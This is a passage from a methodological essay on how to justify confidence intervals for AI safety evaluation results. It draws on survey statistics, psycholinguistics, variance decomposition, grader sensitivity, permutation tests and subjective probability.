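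For safety prompts, the population that answers Fisher's question is rather narrow. The causal conditions behind a set of 400 handwritten requests include the three or four people who wrote them, their instructions, the examples they had seen and the models they tried the requests on. The matching population is everything those people would have written if they had kept writing forever under the same conditions. The idea is coherent, but few readers of a system card want to know that population's failure rate.

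Fisher's argument also covers only independent measurements, such as throws of a die. People who write prompts are influenced by the ones they have already written. They avoid repeating themselves, reuse tricks that worked and move on to another subject when they have enough requests about weapons. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook by Udny Yule, similarly warns that the standard formula for a proportion holds only if the places and periods that the observations come from do not differ in any way that can affect the proportion.

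Three years later, in *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) admitted that nobody had yet strictly defined such a population, and that the idea needed "a more precise logical specification".

### Berk and Freedman's objection

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object to the way researchers use such populations. They argue that the usual standard error follows mathematically from random sampling, so anyone who applies it to a convenience sample makes a factual claim about how the data came about, whether they mean to or not. They consider what that claim could be, using the example of a researcher who wants to know what share of the women in a shelter for victims of domestic abuse would like a restraining order.

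The researcher could treat the women now in the shelter as the whole population. The share then has no sampling uncertainty, and it may be all the staff need for planning. But it implies nothing about other shelters or future residents. An evaluator takes this option when the only aim is to measure how a model does on one set of prompts.

Or the researcher could name a real population, such as everyone who stayed in any shelter in the area over the past year, and assume that the current residents are a random sample of it. Berk and Freedman find this implausible. Family violence varies with the season, and one shelter may turn away women with children while another takes them. Admissions also depend on each other, because staff who have had trouble with one resident may refuse the next woman like her. The equivalent in AI testing is to treat the conversations an engineer saved from last month's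 log as a random sample of that log. This assumption is probably false, but at least someone could check it by drawing a real random sample from the log and comparing the failure rates.

Finally, the researcher could imagine both the population and the sampling. The population would then be all the residents that the social processes behind family violence and shelter admissions could have produced. Nobody could study these women, even with unlimited time and money. Berk and Freedman say that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They also say that researchers define such a population in an essentially circular way, as whatever population the sample could be a random sample of.

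The circularity matters because it means that no evidence could count against the interval. Suppose a team writes 400 harmful requests and a model fails on 5% of them, with an interval of 2.9% to 7.1%. A second team follows the same written brief, writes another 400 requests and finds a failure rate of 12%. The first team can dismiss the apparent contradiction by replying that the second team's requests came from a different population. It can give the same reply to any other result if its only definition of "requests like ours" is the one that makes the first set a random sample.

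Berk and Freedman don't rule out the third option in principle, but they ask the investigator to name the social processes that generated the data, explain how these work and show why the result should resemble a random draw. "Hand-waving is inadequate," they write, and they doubt that anyone could make this case for the shelter. In their view, imaginary populations are attractive because they seem to excuse the investigator from understanding where the data came from. To meet their demand, an evaluator would have to describe how the writers chose topics, when they stopped, which drafts they threw away and whether they tried the prompts on a model first. Few safety reports describe any of this in enough detail.

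The same objection applies to mixed models that treat the difficulties of benchmark questions as random draws. Berk and Freedman criticise statisticians who combine the results of many studies by treating the studies as random draws from a population of possible studies. They ask "Which potential studies are we talking about" and what number the analysis is supposed to estimate. We can likewise ask which potential benchmark questions a mixed model refers to.

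Hirschauer and colleagues take a slightly softer position. They report that the economist Frank Denton called the superpopulation a rhetorical device, the "great urn of nature", but they accept that it can make sense when a fairly stable system produced the data and will go on operating. Their example is a study of education and birth rates in all United Nations member states. Because it covers every country, the study has no sampling error in the ordinary sense, but a researcher might believe that the same regularities will hold in the next period. They require that researcher to state how long the system is supposed to stay the same, since otherwise nobody can judge whether the belief is plausible.

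They are stricter about convenience samples. If a researcher surveys the 100 students who happen to be in a classroom on a Monday morning, any superpopulation is limited to a random process involving those 100 students, and the results don't extend to students in general. By the same reasoning, a superpopulation for 400 handwritten prompts could contain other answers to those prompts, but no other prompts.

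### Models as testable hypotheses

Survey statisticians who favour model-based inference have a good reply to much of this. In 1970, Richard Royall argued that the justification should come from a statistical model of the outcomes rather than from a random draw. Once an evaluator has run a sample of prompts from a log, only the outcomes of the prompts nobody ran are uncertain. Picking prompt 17 at random reveals nothing about prompt 18, so the evaluator needs a model that connects the two. This approach treats the outcomes as random instead of the selection, and the evaluator predicts the unseen outcomes from the seen ones. It does not require every prompt to have an equal chance of selection, or even a random draw.

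Suppose a log contains 1,000 requests about weapons and 9,000 about harassment. An engineer picks 200 of each by judgement. The model fails on 20 of the weapons requests and 4 of the harassment requests, so the raw failure rate is 24 in 400, or 6%. The evaluator assumes that every request within a category has the same chance of producing a failure, independently of the others. The 800 untested weapons requests should then contain about 80 failures and the 8,800 untested harassment requests about 176. Adding the 24 observed failures gives 280 in 10,000, or 2.8%. The standard error under these assumptions is about 0.9 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 4.6%.

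The charge of circularity doesn't apply to this estimate, because the population is a real log and the evaluator has stated the assumptions openly enough for others to dispute them. The approach also corrects for the engineer's decision to pick as many weapons requests as harassment requests. Its defenders can add that few real surveys achieve truly random samples either. Hirschauer and colleagues note that response rates are often no more than 20%, so a pollster who draws a perfect random sample still needs a model of who answers.

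The weak assumption is that the untested requests in each category resemble the tested ones. The evaluator has to treat all the requests in a category as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. If the engineer picked requests that looked difficult, the untested ones may cause failures only a fifth as often. The log would then contain about 75 failures, or 0.75%, which is below the bottom of the interval. The evaluator could not detect this problem from the 400 results, because they contain no information about the requests that the engineer passed over.

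The traditional answer to this worry is to check the assumed population against the data. Fisher admitted that the choice of a hypothetical population is a matter of experience, but thought a rigorous test of its fit to the data would remove the danger. Such tests can reveal little when the data are only a failure rate. Any list of 20 failures and 380 successes fits a population with a 5% failure rate perfectly, whatever process produced the list. An evaluator can test more when the data have more structure, such as topics, authors or results from several models. Keller and colleagues could estimate how difficult each question was because 22 models had answered it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they found that the chemistry questions were harder than those in physics and biology. But this kind of check only compares questions inside the benchmark with each other,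 so it can't show whether they resemble questions outside it.

Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping made a related criticism in 1983. They showed that a survey model's errors can be too small to detect in the sample, yet still produce intervals that contain the true value much less often than stated. Roderick Little, who defends the model-based approach, argued in 2004 that the solution is to use models that make weak assumptions and account for the sampling design. That is sensible when there is a design, but an evaluator with hand-picked prompts has to guess how they were selected before modeling the selection.

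Both camps agree that a statistical model can be tested by using it to predict new data. Berk and Freedman recommend repeating a study instead of calculating what would happen if someone did, and they say that correct forecasts would be strong evidence for a model. If four teams write prompts from the same brief, the results from three teams can be used to forecast the failure rate on the fourth team's prompts. An accurate forecast would support extending the result to a fifth team's prompts, but not to prompts from the public.

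### The interval as a conditional statement

A more modest defence is available to an evaluator who doesn't claim that the prompts are like a random sample. The evaluator says only that if they were, the chance error would be about this large. The "±" is then arithmetic that nobody can dispute. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, the linguist Kilgarriff (2005) points out that false assumptions are often useful in science, and that the problem arises when people overlook that the assumption is false and draw inappropriate conclusions.

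The conditional statement is most useful for discouraging weak claims. Suppose one model fails on 5% of a set of 400 prompts and another fails on 6% of a different set of 400. Even if both sets were random draws from the same population, the one-point difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so it would not justify advertising the first model as safer.

The conditional statement is much less useful for supporting a claim. If the rates were 5% and 15%, it would imply that the gap is almost certainly not due to chance in the draw. But the second set's writers may have been more cunning, and the standard error doesn't account for that. The statement "if the prompts were a random draw, the interval would contain the target 95% of the time" also gives no coverage figure for prompts that were not randomly drawn.

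The conditional figure is not a fully reliable minimum. Evaluators often fix the number of prompts in each policy area, which makes repeated sets more alike than random draws would be. In an extreme case, a model always fails in half of the areas and never in the other half. Every set of 400 prompts with the same balance of areas would then give a failure rate of exactly 50%, but the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Prompts that copy one another have the opposite effect, making repeated sets less alike, and in practice this effect may often be larger.

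### The dispute over words in psychology

Psychologists had a very similar argument in the 1970s. They often test people on lists of words to draw conclusions about language in general. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert H. Clark argued that their standard methods did not justify such conclusions.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman (1964). Two experimenters want to find out whether people do better at a task with nouns than with verbs. Each picks nouns and verbs at random and tests them on a group of participants. If the first experimenter happens to pick easy nouns, nearly all the participants will do better on nouns, and the standard test will find a highly significant difference. The second experimenter, using different words, could find an equally significant difference in the opposite direction. The standard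 test accounts for random variation among participants but not among words. The experimenters want to generalise to other words, which requires treating the words as random effects, but they treat them as fixed effects.

Clark's remedy was to test each result twice. One test, F1, measures the effect against variation between participants, and the other, F2, measures it against variation between words. Clark then combined them into a single figure,

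min F′ = (F1 × F2)/(F1 + F2),

which is always smaller than either. If F1 and F2 are both 6, for instance, min F′ is 3. A result has to be fairly consistent across both people and words to pass.

The error that Clark described can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the effect did not exist. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 used alone gave a significant result at least ten times as often as it should have. Min F′ did much better, although it gave too few significant results when the words differed little from one another.

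Edward Wike and James Church replied to Clark in 1976 that nobody had sampled the words at random. Unlike Coleman's experimenters, who pick words at random, real experimenters usually choose them for a purpose, such as to get a particular length or frequency. Treating the words as random effects in the analysis does not make them a random sample. Clark's side could reply that psychologists do not sample their participants at random either. They use whichever students turn up, and few people objected to the standard test on that ground. This reply treats words and participants consistently, but a critic like Freedman would conclude that there is no statistical basis for generalising to other words or to other people.

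Clark's view largely prevailed in practice. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, write that it had a profound effect on how researchers analysed such experiments, but they also describe common misconceptions about it. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their argument, Clark's calculation assumes that experimenters sample words randomly and independently within each condition, which they often don't. When an experimenter carefully matches the words in the two conditions, or rotates the same words through both, differences between words are much less likely to be mistaken for an effect, and F1 is enough. Similarly, running two AI models on the same prompts ensures that neither gets easier prompts, but the size of the difference between the models may still be specific to those prompts.

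*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to language models in a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. It warns that researchers who ignore the variation between individual items risk false positives caused by the particular sample they used. This is a good reason to prefer Miller's wider interval to one that ignores differences between prompts. Wike and Church's objection still stands, however, because an evaluator who reports the wider interval still hasn't identified the population it is about.

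### What "prompts like these" leaves open

People who collect texts to study a language face the same difficulty, since nobody can list everything written in English. Koplenig (2019) applied Berk and Freedman's argument to these collections, called corpora. Lancaster University's *Corpus Representativeness* repeats the linguist Douglas Biber's advice to define the limits of the population as clearly as possible. For a safety test, the phrase "prompts like these" leaves those limits largely undefined.

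Suppose a set of 400 harmful requests contains 200 blunt ones and 200 that disguise the request as fiction or research. A model fails on 1% of the blunt requests and 15% of the disguised ones. The overall failure rate is 8%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 5.3% to 10.7%. The rate would be 1.7% in a population where 5% of requests are disguised, and 13.6% in one where 90% are. Both figures lie outside the interval, even though both populations consist entirely of requests like those in the set. Because the evaluator chose the half-and-half split, the set can't be used to determine which figure is right.

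The same problem arises for every feature that affects failure. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, so a population rate depends on the share given to each combination. Equal shares and the shares found in real traffic are both reasonable choices, and they may give quite different rates. Wording matters too. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that even slight changes in wording or sentence structure could considerably change how well the models of that time performed. So requests for the same forbidden information have no definite failure rate until someone specifies how often each phrasing occurs.

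Difficulty is even harder to specify. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers had given the GPQA-Diamond questions and how the 22 models did on them. If that is also true of safety prompts, an evaluator can't fix the difficulty of a population by asking writers for "hard" ones. When engineers keep only the prompts that an earlier model failed, the population depends on which model they used as the filter. It also depends on how hard the writers tried, since a request revised twenty times until a model complies is different from a first draft.

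The imaginary population could include each distinct request once, or once for every time someone sends it. Defining the population also means specifying each prompt's context, including any system prompt and earlier conversation. Adding the claude.ai system prompt removed most of Claude Fable 5.1's failures.

An evaluator who settled all of this would hardly need an imaginary population. If the shares came from real traffic, the evaluator could draw prompts at random from the log. If they came from written rules, the evaluator could turn the rules into a program that makes each choice with a known probability. The program might pick a topic, a language and a disguise at random and have a language model write the request. Its prompts would be independent draws from an unlimited supply, as in Fisher's example of the die, and the evaluator could meet Berk and Freedman's demand by publishing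 the code.

Some safety tests already come close to this. In Anthropic's test on influence operations, a language model generates ten conversations from each scenario. These can reasonably count as a random sample of what it would produce from that scenario, provided nobody discarded any. Experts chose the scenarios, so those don't count as a random sample. An interval based on the ten conversations would describe what Claude Opus 4.6 does when it plays a given manipulator. Anthropic would have to study real cases to find out whether human manipulators behave the same way.

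## What uncertainty is left if these prompts are all that matters?

An evaluator who makes claims only about the prompts in the test doesn't need to imagine a larger population. The evaluator runs all of them, so the finite population correction reduces the sampling error to zero, and it no longer matters who wrote the prompts or why. The main uncertainty left is in the model's answers, because a model may fail on a prompt in one run and handle it safely in the next.

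A model's response to the same prompt can vary because the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Anyone with access to the model can repeat this process, unlike a draw from an imaginary population. This repeatable randomness justifies a confidence interval for the fixed-set rate, the model's long-run failure rate on exactly these prompts. Even if someone picked the prompts to make the model look bad, a suitable interval would still have about its stated coverage.

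The runs do need to be independent of each other. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that runs are not independent if the company serving the model reuses stored answers or if the service changes during the test.

### Splitting the variance

As in Miller's formulas, let x be the probability that the model fails on a particular prompt in a single run. Its average over the n prompts is the fixed-set rate, p, and a single answer has variance x(1 − x). Write W for the average of x(1 − x) over the prompts. The variances of the n answers add up to nW, and dividing by n² gives a variance of W/n for the observed failure rate. If the evaluator runs each prompt R times, the variance falls to W/(nR), and

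standard error for the fixed-set rate = √(W/(nR)).

The textbook formula has p(1 − p) where this one has W. To see what the difference consists of, let B be the variance of x across the prompts, which is the average of (x − p)². Expanding the square gives B = (average of x²) − p². Since W = p − (average of x²), adding the two gives

W + B = p(1 − p).

The textbook standard error therefore includes both the variation between runs, W, and the variation between prompts, B. Including B is appropriate under the superpopulation assumption, because a new draw of prompts would have new values of x. If the prompts stay the same, so do their values of x, and B contributes no error. With R runs per prompt, the variance for the superpopulation rate is (B + W/R)/n, so extra runs reduce only the W term.

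Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The model never fails on 970 of them and fails half the time on the other 30. The fixed-set rate is 1.5%. W is 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, p(1 − p) is 0.014775, and B is the difference, 0.007275. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Target | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set rate | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Superpopulation rate | 0.38 | 0.28 |

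As the number of runs grows, the standard error for the fixed-set rate approaches zero, while the standard error for the superpopulation rate stays above 0.27. An evaluator who treated the 10,000 answers from ten runs as independent draws would report 0.12, which is wrong for both rates.

The evaluator has to estimate W, which takes at least two runs per prompt. If a single run of 1,000 prompts produces 15 failures, it might be that those 15 prompts always fail and the rest never fail, in which case W is zero and every run would give the same result. Or each of the 1,000 prompts might fail 1.5% of the time, which would make W equal to p(1 − p) and the textbook formula correct. W is never larger than p(1 − p), so an evaluator with one answer per prompt can use the textbook standard error as an upper limit. If Anthropic ran each harmful request once and calculated its ±0.73 with the textbook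 formula, that interval is probably wider than the fixed-set rate requires.

With two runs per prompt, the evaluator can estimate W as half the share of prompts on which exactly one run fails. In the example, the two runs should differ on about 15 of the 1,000 prompts, or 1.5%, which gives an estimate of about 0.0075. With R runs per prompt, the evaluator calculates q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1) for each prompt, where q is the share of its runs that fail, and averages the results.

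Like the usual formula, this estimate gives an interval of zero width when the model never fails, but an evaluator can still calculate an upper limit. If the fixed-set rate is p, the probability of no failures in nR independent answers is at most (1 − p)^(nR), however the failures are spread over the prompts. For 10,000 answers and a rate of 0.03%, this bound is about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in ten runs of 1,000 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fixed-set rate is below 0.03%, without assuming anything about where the prompts came from.

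### How much the target matters in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance for 16 language models on programming problems from the website LeetCode. They took the 100 most recent public problems, dropped one because of missing responses, and ran each model five times per problem under each of two prompt templates, which gave 15,840 graded answers. The scores are success rates, which have the same standard errors as the corresponding failure rates. The researchers acknowledge that they did not draw the problems at random from a defined population and call the superpopulation interpretation an idealisation.

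On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so most of the variance was between problems. For a typical model, treating all 495 answers under one template as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, that interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 points for the new-problem interval and 4.1 points for the fixed-set interval.

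To check coverage, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of results from known success probabilities, for each of three models. The choice of target mattered least in the results based on Gemini 3 Flash:

| Nominal 95% interval | Width | Contained the fixed-set rate | Contained the rate for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all answers as independent | 6.8 points | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| Resamples problems, then runs | 13.0 points | 100% | 94.9% |
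| Based on variation between runs only | 4.4 points | 94.5% | 48.4% |

For the other two models, the 95% interval based on variation between runs contained the rate for new problems only 34.7% and 11.7% of the time. An interval meant for a fixed set of problems can therefore miss the rate for new problems more often than not. In some cases, the interval was also slightly too narrow for the fixed set. It contained the fixed-set rate 91.3% of the time for the simulated model whose answers varied least between runs.

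According to these measurements, repeating each problem an unlimited number of times would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times, mainly to estimate the two parts of the variance, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. An evaluator who cares only about the fixed set should spend the budget on more runs instead, because adding problems would change the set being measured.

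NIST found a similar gap in its comparison of 22 models. Its "benchmark accuracy" is the success-rate version of the fixed-set rate. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the usual standard error, which suits generalized accuracy, gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide. Two reasoning tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, show how the split between within-question variance (W) and between-question variance (B) can vary. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On Penguins, the models were more consistent from run to run on individual questions, but their performance varied more between questions. For a model that scores 83% on both tasks, W and B must add up to about 0.14 on each, so a task with less of one has more of the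 other. The smaller W on Penguins would make the model's fixed-set score more repeatable there.

### How many of the prompts can fail

A fixed-set failure rate of 1.5% may result from very different situations. Thirty prompts may fail half the time, or a thousand may each fail occasionally. An evaluator might prefer to know what share of the prompts fail at least half the time, or what share ever fail.

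*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs intervals for such shares when the set of problems is fixed. The method tests every way the success probabilities might be spread over the problems and rejects those that make the observed counts too unlikely, treating only the variation between runs as random. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the target among the possibilities that remain. Ye proves that it has at least 95% coverage for any number of problems and runs, whatever the true probabilities.

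A common alternative is to treat the observed success rate on each problem as the true one and resample the problems by computer. In Ye's simulations, this bootstrap had clearly less than 95% coverage in 41 of 135 settings. It did worse on real data, where Ye resampled from 10,000 stored answers per problem. For a measure of how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, the lowest coverage was 0% with 32 answers per problem and 70% with 512. One reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of showing no failures in 32 runs, in which case the bootstrap uses a failure rate of zero.

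Ye's own intervals contained the target in every simulated case, but each setting was repeated at most 30 times, so the proof is better evidence than the simulation. The guarantee makes the intervals wider. In a larger check, the limits they are based on failed in at most 0.2% of simulated datasets, when 5% would have been acceptable.

No method can put a useful upper limit on the share of prompts that can ever fail, unless nearly all of them have already failed. A prompt with no failures in 128 runs may still fail once in ten thousand runs. Ye therefore reports only a lower limit on this share, which is the share of problems on which the outcome has occurred at least once. In the worked example, an evaluator could assume that the 970 prompts "never fail" but could not establish it by running them.

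### Graders, wordings and settings

Whether an answer counts as a failure also depends on the grader, which in many safety tests is another language model. If the grader's verdicts vary at random, the evaluator can have every new answer graded afresh. Then x is the probability that the model gives an answer that the grader marks as a failure, and the formulas above still hold. But repeating the test with the same grader does not show how a different grader would have judged the answers.

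Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much grading affects results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Four models answered 36 demonstration prompts, which gave 141 answers after exclusions. Three grader models then rated the same answers under different wordings of the grading instructions, with repeated calls. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Another 16.7% came from graders differing over particular answers, and 12.4% from wordings that affected graders differently. Differences between answers within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. Repeated calls to the same grader and the wording's effect on all graders together each contributed less than 0.5%. An interval based on repeated calls alone would therefore have left out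 nearly all the variation Messing found.

It is less clear that the missing variation belongs in a confidence interval. Messing treats the test items and the wordings as random, to generalise to others that "might have been drawn". Messing treats temperature and the grader models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of graders. But researchers choose wordings deliberately too. Messing requires all the variants to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, and nobody draws them from a list. Treating wordings as random applies the superpopulation assumption to instructions instead of prompts. In this experiment, only the repeated calls involved a chance process that the evaluator could run again.

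Suppose three graders put a model's failure rate at 4%, 5% and 9% on the same answers. A reader learns more from those three numbers than from an average of 6% with a "±", because the "±" would refer to a population of graders that no one has defined. Messing likewise recommends reporting the effect of fixed choices alongside the estimate, as a measure of sensitivity, although the study's projected intervals add a term for differences between graders. When the target was the average over a fixed panel, those intervals had 99% to 100% coverage, so they were wider than necessary. An evaluator who wants to generalise over wordings could list fifty acceptable ones and draw five at random, which would justify the interval in the same way that drawing prompts at random does.

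Ignoring these choices can still mislead a reader who wants a result that doesn't depend on them. Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, aimed to estimate the average over three graders and five wordings. Intervals from a single grader and wording contained that average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the added comparisons narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination rather than around the average.

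Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. OpenAI similarly warns that resampling the model's attempts at each problem, as it does to compute intervals in its system cards, "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, uses intervals based on reruns, which separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16. The published intervals are too narrow for a reader interested in other tasks or harnesses, but they are the right kind for anyone who only wants to know how the models do on these 89 tasks with this harness.

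### If the model always gives the same answer

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. If this makes the answers repeatable, x is 0 or 1 for every prompt, so W and the standard error are both zero. The evaluator can then report a count, such as 20 failures in 400 prompts, without an interval.

A count taken at temperature zero applies only to that setting. Suppose that on each of 30 prompts a model has a 51% chance of refusing and a 49% chance of helping, and that the first token decides which it does. At temperature zero it refuses all 30 every time, but at an ordinary temperature it would help about half the time. Messing notes that setting the temperature to zero hides this uncertainty instead of removing it.

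A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that differences in computing infrastructure alone could make accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, so running the set twice is worthwhile even at temperature zero.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models sample their answers, the difference between their fixed-set rates has a standard error of √((W₁ + W₂)/(nR)), because the chance errors in their runs are independent. Suppose a second model fails half the time on 38 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 1.9%, compared with 1.5% for the model in the worked example. With ten runs each, the difference has a standard error of 0.13 points and a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7 points, so the second model does worse on these prompts.

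That conclusion may not hold for the wider population of prompts. If the rival's 38 prompts are all different from the first model's 30, the superpopulation standard error of the difference is 0.43 points, and the interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.2. A different selection of prompts might easily have favoured the rival. As NIST observed, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

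Ye provides a real example, using 1,060 mathematics problems and 128 answers per problem from each of two models, a small model and a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least half the time was between 56.9% and 65.3% for the original model and between 67.0% and 72.4% for the further-trained one. The interval for the difference, 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points, excludes zero. Ye limits the finding to that benchmark and automatic grader, and doesn't offer it as evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

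Suppose instead that each of two models always gives the same answer to the same prompt. On 400 prompts, model A fails 20 times and model B fails 32 times. They both fail on 14 prompts, only A fails on 6, and only B fails on 18. B's failure rate on these prompts is exactly 3 points higher, and rerunning them won't change that. An evaluator may still ask whether the difference is a pattern that needs an explanation or an imbalance that could easily arise by chance.

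### A significance level without sampling

Freedman and Lane (1983), in *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*, proposed a way to ask that question without treating the data as random. Their companion report, *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, applies the idea to all 584 applicants to a large graduate department at Berkeley in 1973–74. The department accepted 28% of the men and 24% of the women. A standard test gives a significance level of about 0.26, conventionally read as the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work. But the applicants were not a random sample, their sex was not randomly assigned, and Freedman and Lane found it fanciful to imagine the admissions process repeating itself.

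They suggest imagining every way to divide the same 584 people into two groups, such as by handedness, by the first letter of their surnames or on a whim. Most of these divisions have nothing to do with admissions, yet about a quarter of all the divisions would produce a larger difference in acceptance rates, as measured by the test statistic, than the division by sex. So the gap between men and women was not unusual. The significance level is "simply a descriptive statistic" that shows where the real data fall among the possible rearrangements.

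The evaluator can swap the two models' labels, A and B, on individual prompts. Swapping changes nothing where both models had the same result, which leaves 24 prompts and about 16.8 million possible labellings. Only 2.3% of those labellings split the 24 failures 18 to 6 or more unevenly. The observed split is therefore more lopsided than an arbitrary labelling would usually produce, which is a reason to check what the 18 prompts that only B failed have in common.

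Researchers call this calculation a sign-flip test, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses it for most of its measurements on language models. Its meaning depends on where the data came from. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes tests that rely on a physical act of randomisation from "quasi-randomization tests", which may use the same arithmetic but have a different basis for inference. If an experimenter had tossed a coin within each pair to decide which unit got a treatment, swapping the labels would produce an assignment that could have happened, but no one randomly decides which answers come from model A.

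If the two models sample their answers, however, the 2.3% is an ordinary significance level for the hypothesis that they have the same failure probability on each of these prompts. Under that hypothesis, either model is equally likely to be the one that failed on each of the 24 prompts where the results differ. If the models' answers are repeatable, the hypothesis is already known to be false, and the 2.3% is only descriptive.

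The main weakness of the descriptive interpretation is that the analyst chooses the rearrangements and has to argue that the resulting datasets are comparable with the real one. The interpretation also gives no interval. Still, Vokey (1998), in *Statistics without probability*, similarly argued that psychologists could separate significance from claims about a population. According to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020), Freedman and Lane offered a procedure as an interpretation and did not intend it as a formal test, but it has since become a standard one.

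### The price of a fixed set

An interval for the fixed-set rate applies only to the prompts in that set. If the evaluator in the worked example ran each of the 1,000 prompts a thousand times, the standard error would fall below 0.01 percentage points. The interval would narrow to about 1.48% to 1.52%, but it could not be used to predict how the model would respond to a new prompt, even one the same person wrote on the same afternoon.

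The chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes generalising to more test items of the same kind from generalising to differently worded items, other task formats and real use. It argues that narrower intervals help only with the first. An interval for the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't support generalising even to more items of the same kind.

The fixed-set rate is the right target when a developer wants to know whether an update has made the model worse on a list of known problem cases, or when another laboratory wants to check whether it gets the same result from the same test. Its interval is justified for these purposes because anyone can repeat the chance process behind it by running the same prompts again. But a system card's readers usually want to know about harmful requests in general. If a developer switches from one run per prompt to ten and reports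 the fixed-set interval, those readers will see the margin of error shrink to about a third of its former size, even though the test contains no new prompts.

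## Can the evaluator's own uncertainty justify an interval?

An evaluator who has run 1,000 prompts usually has some opinion about how the model would handle the next one, even if the prompts were not randomly sampled. On the subjective view of probability, that opinion can support an interval. The view's best-known advocates, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage, held that a probability measures how strongly a particular person expects something, so it can apply to an event that will never be repeated. Savage made the case to statisticians in *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, a lecture published in 1962.

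De Finetti explained these probabilities in terms of bets. An evaluator who gives a prompt a 2% probability of failure considers 2 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model fails. If the evaluator would also pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model does not fail, they would spend $1.01 on the pair and get back exactly a dollar. A person whose prices never guarantee a loss like this is called coherent, and coherent prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

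An interval built from such probabilities is a credible interval. For a 95% credible interval, the evaluator's own probability that that particular range contains the target is 95%, so the evaluator doesn't have to specify a repeatable process.

### Exchangeable prompts

To learn about new prompts from old ones, the evaluator needs a belief that connects them. De Finetti used exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the prompts doesn't affect the probabilities of their outcomes. Someone who regards three prompts as exchangeable thinks that a single failure among them is equally likely to come first, second or third. An evaluator who knows that the third prompt is much harder than the others can't regard them as exchangeable.

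Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. An evaluator with no idea how often a model fails might assign a probability of 1/2 to failure on the first prompt, then raise it to 2/3 for the next prompt after a failure or lower it to 1/3 after a safe answer. A failure followed by a safe answer then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a safe answer followed by a failure. The two outcomes are exchangeable because their order doesn't affect the probability, but they are not independent because the first changes what the evaluator expects of the second.

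De Finetti's representation theorem shows what such opinions amount to. Let each outcome X be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a person regards an endless series of prompts as exchangeable, the probability they give to any particular run of n outcomes with s failures has the form

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of those outcomes if every prompt failed independently with probability θ. The integral averages this over all values of θ, with weights μ. So a person with exchangeable opinions assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown failure rate θ and whose uncertainty about θ before the test is μ. This μ is called a prior distribution. The person must also expect the share of failures to approach some value as the series continues.

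The unknown rate therefore follows from a judgement about the prompts. De Finetti derived it from a person's probabilities for outcomes, without assuming that a population exists or that anyone drew from it. Miller's framework instead assumes a superpopulation with a failure rate and derives the probabilities of outcomes from that rate.

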